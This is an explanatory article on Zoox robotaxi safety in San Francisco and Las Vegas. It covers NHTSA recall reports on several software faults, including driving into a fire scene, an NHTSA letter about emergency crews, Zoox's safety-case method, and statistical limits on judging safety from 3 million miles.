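On 8 May 2025, an electric scooter rider in San Francisco hit a stopped, empty robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move. It did not touch the rider, whose minor injuries came from the collision, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025).

Zoox found that its software could lose track of a person lying in certain spots next to the vehicle when it was stopped or moving at less than half a metre per second (about 1 mph). The company considered this very unlikely at higher speeds. If the person was on the ground because of a collision, a separate system would detect the impact and alert the remote staff.

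The scooter rider ran into the robotaxi, so the crash is weak evidence of how well the robotaxi drives. The 2,650-kilogram vehicle then set off with the rider on the ground beside it, which is more worrying and may have been the most dangerous of the five faults. Zoox again stopped all its driverless vehicles, this time for almost two weeks.

#### Crossing the lane line

On 26 August 2025 a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposite lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched for similar events and had found 62 by 5 December, or about four a week. It reported no collisions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025).

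The software sometimes got this wrong by mislabelling double-parked vehicles, reacting badly to an unexpected change of route, or trying clumsily to avoid blocking a junction. An update on 7 November fixed only some of the cases, and Zoox needed another in December.

The repair took nearly four months, and Zoox opened its free service to the public in Las Vegas two weeks after the first event. The company's chronology mentions no pause in driverless operations this time. It is impossible to say whether 62 is a high number without knowing how many junctions the vehicles crossed, but a robotaxi stopped in front of an oncoming lane depends on other drivers to notice it.

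#### The fire in Las Vegas

The smoke recall followed an incident in Las Vegas on 20 June 2026, seven weeks before the first paid rides. An empty robotaxi drove into the scene of a fire that crews were still fighting, which was hidden by heavy smoke. It braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. One of Zoox's remote staff guided it as it reversed out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

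The scene had no cones around it when the robotaxi arrived. Firefighters put some out afterwards, blocking two of the three through lanes. Cones might have kept the vehicle out, but crews who have just reached a fire may have more urgent work, and a human driver would normally know to avoid thick smoke and emergency vehicles even without cones.

Zoox found no injuries and no similar events. While it worked on the new software, it strengthened its existing measures for keeping vehicles away from fires. The final update improved the software's ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke.

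The recall report doesn't say how long the robotaxi was in the way or whether it delayed the firefighters, but it says the fault could impede first responders and increase the risk of a crash.

### Crashes and stoppages missing from the recall reports

The recall files place three events in Las Vegas: the motorcycle crash in 2024, the driveway crash in 2025 and the fire in 2026. Three is a minimum, because a manufacturer files a recall when it identifies a safety defect. A crash caused entirely by another driver would not lead to a recall, and neither would most minor scrapes. A full count for Las Vegas would have to start with the crash reports that companies submit under NHTSA's standing order, which the agency publishes.

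Stoppages are even harder to count. Zoox has had to report certain stops to NHTSA under both federal exemptions, but a search found no published list of them for Las Vegas. A delay of a few minutes at a green light rarely makes the news, so the lack of press reports is only weak evidence that such stops are rare.

The recall reports are also limited as evidence because Zoox wrote them. Zoox had to satisfy NHTSA, which discussed several of the events with the company, but nobody has published an independent reconstruction of the driveway crash or the drive into the smoke.

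### NHTSA's letter about emergency crews

About three weeks after the fire, in the second week of July 2026, Morrison sent developers NHTSA's warning about driverless vehicles obstructing first responders. According to a CNBC report carried by Inland News Today, the letter listed three kinds of incident:

- driving into active emergency scenes
- blocking the path of ambulances or firefighters
- failing to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones

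The letter addressed the whole industry, so it is not evidence that Zoox did all these things. However, the one known Zoox incident closely matches those listed. Zoox had told NHTSA about the fire on 25 June, and the agency may have had it in mind, though press accounts of the letter do not say so.

Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) put the letter in the week before the recall became public on 17 July, and CNBC wrote that the recall followed the letter. But Zoox's safety committee had decided on the recall on 7 July, in the same week as the letter, after talks with NHTSA that began in June, so the company might well have filed it without the letter.

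On 10 August, the day the fares began, Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, answered questions on television about the fire. She told Fox Business that autonomous vehicles need regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation*).

### How Zoox calculates that its robotaxi is safer

Evans described Zoox's safety standard when the free service opened in September 2025: "Our bar is not perfect. It's being significantly safer than a human driver." Two days after the first paid rides, Axios reported how Zoox judges whether it has met it.

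Zoox predicts how many miles its vehicles will drive, on average, between collisions, between injuries (including minor ones) and between deaths. The prediction covers pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles as well as Zoox's passengers, according to CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), which reproduces the company's explanation. Zoox adds together the risks from its driving software, the vehicle's hardware and the way it runs the fleet, then compares the total with crash data for human drivers, adjusted for the roads and conditions in which the robotaxis operate.

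Zoox uses this calculation to decide whether to release new software, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). The company relies on analysis because it has driven too few miles to rely on experience alone. Zoox vice president Qi Hommes told Axios that 3 million miles of real driving now gave the company "quite a high confidence in our analytical prediction".

Estimating a small fleet's risk in advance is sensible, because waiting for enough crashes to measure it directly would expose the public to that risk first. Including hardware and operational risks is also better than judging the driving alone, since a vehicle with excellent software can still have a brake failure.

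However, as Axios pointed out, publishing a safety case does not prove that a robotaxi is safe, and Zoox used its own method. A prediction can also be wrong if the analysts leave out a situation or underestimate how often it will occur. The robotaxi that drove into the smoke was running software that had been on public roads since 23 April 2026, so the software had presumably passed Zoox's checks. The event shows that those checks can miss a situation firefighters encounter every day, though one event without injuries does not refute a claim about average safety.

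The calculation may also miss some injuries. CleanTechnica describes harm to people "involved in a collision". If Zoox applies that literally, a passenger injured by a seat belt during hard braking would not count unless the vehicle also hit something.

When NHTSA granted the commercial exemption, Peter Kurdock, general counsel of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, said of Zoox's plans that "there really was no data behind the promises", according to Funk and O'Neil. The safety case explains the method, which partly addresses his complaint, but outsiders would still need crash counts and mileage to check the result.

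### Why zero deaths proves little

Neither the recall reports nor the press coverage of Zoox's service mentions any deaths. Human drivers would probably have caused none over the same 3 million miles either, so this doesn't show that Zoox's robotaxis are safer than they are.

NHTSA put the US death rate for 2024 at about 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles. Average human drivers covering the same distance as Zoox would therefore expect:

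3 million × 1.2 ÷ 100 million = 0.036 deaths

An expected 0.036 deaths works out to one death for every 28 fleets of this size. Preliminary figures for 2025 are closer to 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which would lower the expected number to 0.033. If deaths occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none when 0.036 are expected is e^(−0.036), or about 96%.

A much more dangerous driver would probably also have no deaths on record after 3 million miles. At ten times the human death rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance would be 0.36, and the chance of none would be about 70%.

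Zoox would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles were no deadlier than the national average. At the pace of its first eleven months, that would take roughly 76 years. A larger fleet would reach that mileage much sooner, but proving that the vehicles are significantly safer than average would require even more driving.

The national average is also a rough comparison because it includes motorways, country roads and drunk drivers at night, while Zoox's vehicles keep to city streets with moderate speed limits. Zoox is right to adjust its own benchmark for this. The adjustment would probably lower the number of deaths expected from human drivers, which would make a record of zero even less informative.

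### What injury crashes could show sooner

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can be detected after fewer miles. Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the cities where it operates, and that benchmark is useful here.

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark for human drivers, a difference of 841. This implies a benchmark of about 1,025 injury crashes (841 ÷ 0.82). Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 220 million miles by August 2026, so the human rate is roughly four or five injury crashes per million miles. The same method gives approximate rates for serious injuries and for crashes in which an airbag goes off.

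| Event | Human drivers, per million miles | Expected in 3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Death (national rate) | 0.012 | 0.036 |
| Crash with a serious injury or worse | About 0.25 | Less than 1 |
| Crash in which an airbag goes off | About 2 | About 6 |
| Crash with any injury | 4 to 5 | 12 to 15 |

Zoox has therefore driven far enough for a first test. Suppose human drivers would average 12 injury crashes over the same distance on the same roads, the lower end of the range. They would have six or fewer by chance less than 5% of the time, so a count that low in Zoox's 3 million miles would be fairly good evidence that its vehicles had a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. A count near 12 would not support the claim that they are significantly safer.

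Zoox's crash count would have to include crashes that other people caused, because the human benchmark includes them. That would cover the electric scooter that hit a stopped robotaxi, if the collision fell within the period. The count would also have to define injuries much as the benchmark does, and the human rate would need adjusting for Zoox's routes, since the Strip at night has more pedestrians than most streets. The comparison would have to exclude both crashes and miles from test cars with safety drivers.

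Such a test would also show whether Zoox's predictions are accurate. Hommes's confidence in them is reasonable for collisions and minor injuries, because enough of these should already have happened to compare with the forecast. The prediction for deaths is still based almost entirely on the company's analysis.

### Independent research

A search found no independent study of Zoox's crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, says such studies are difficult. Funk and O'Neil reported that most companies do not disclose how far their automated vehicles drive, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. The rules on which incidents to report are also unclear. Robotaxi companies report many minor bumps that human drivers would never mention, so simply comparing the number of incidents each reports would make robotaxis look worse than they are.

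Zoox's round figure of 3 million miles is too imprecise to match to the crashes. A researcher would need the mileage for each city and month.

IIHS was able to study about 50 million miles of Waymo's driverless travel. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. This is good evidence that a robotaxi can be safer than a human driver, but not that Zoox's is, because the two companies use different vehicles, sensors and software. Waymo's record cannot show whether Zoox's software will notice a person on the ground or a street full of smoke.

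Waymo's crash rate varied widely by city. It was 76% lower than the rate for human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where IIHS had relatively little data.
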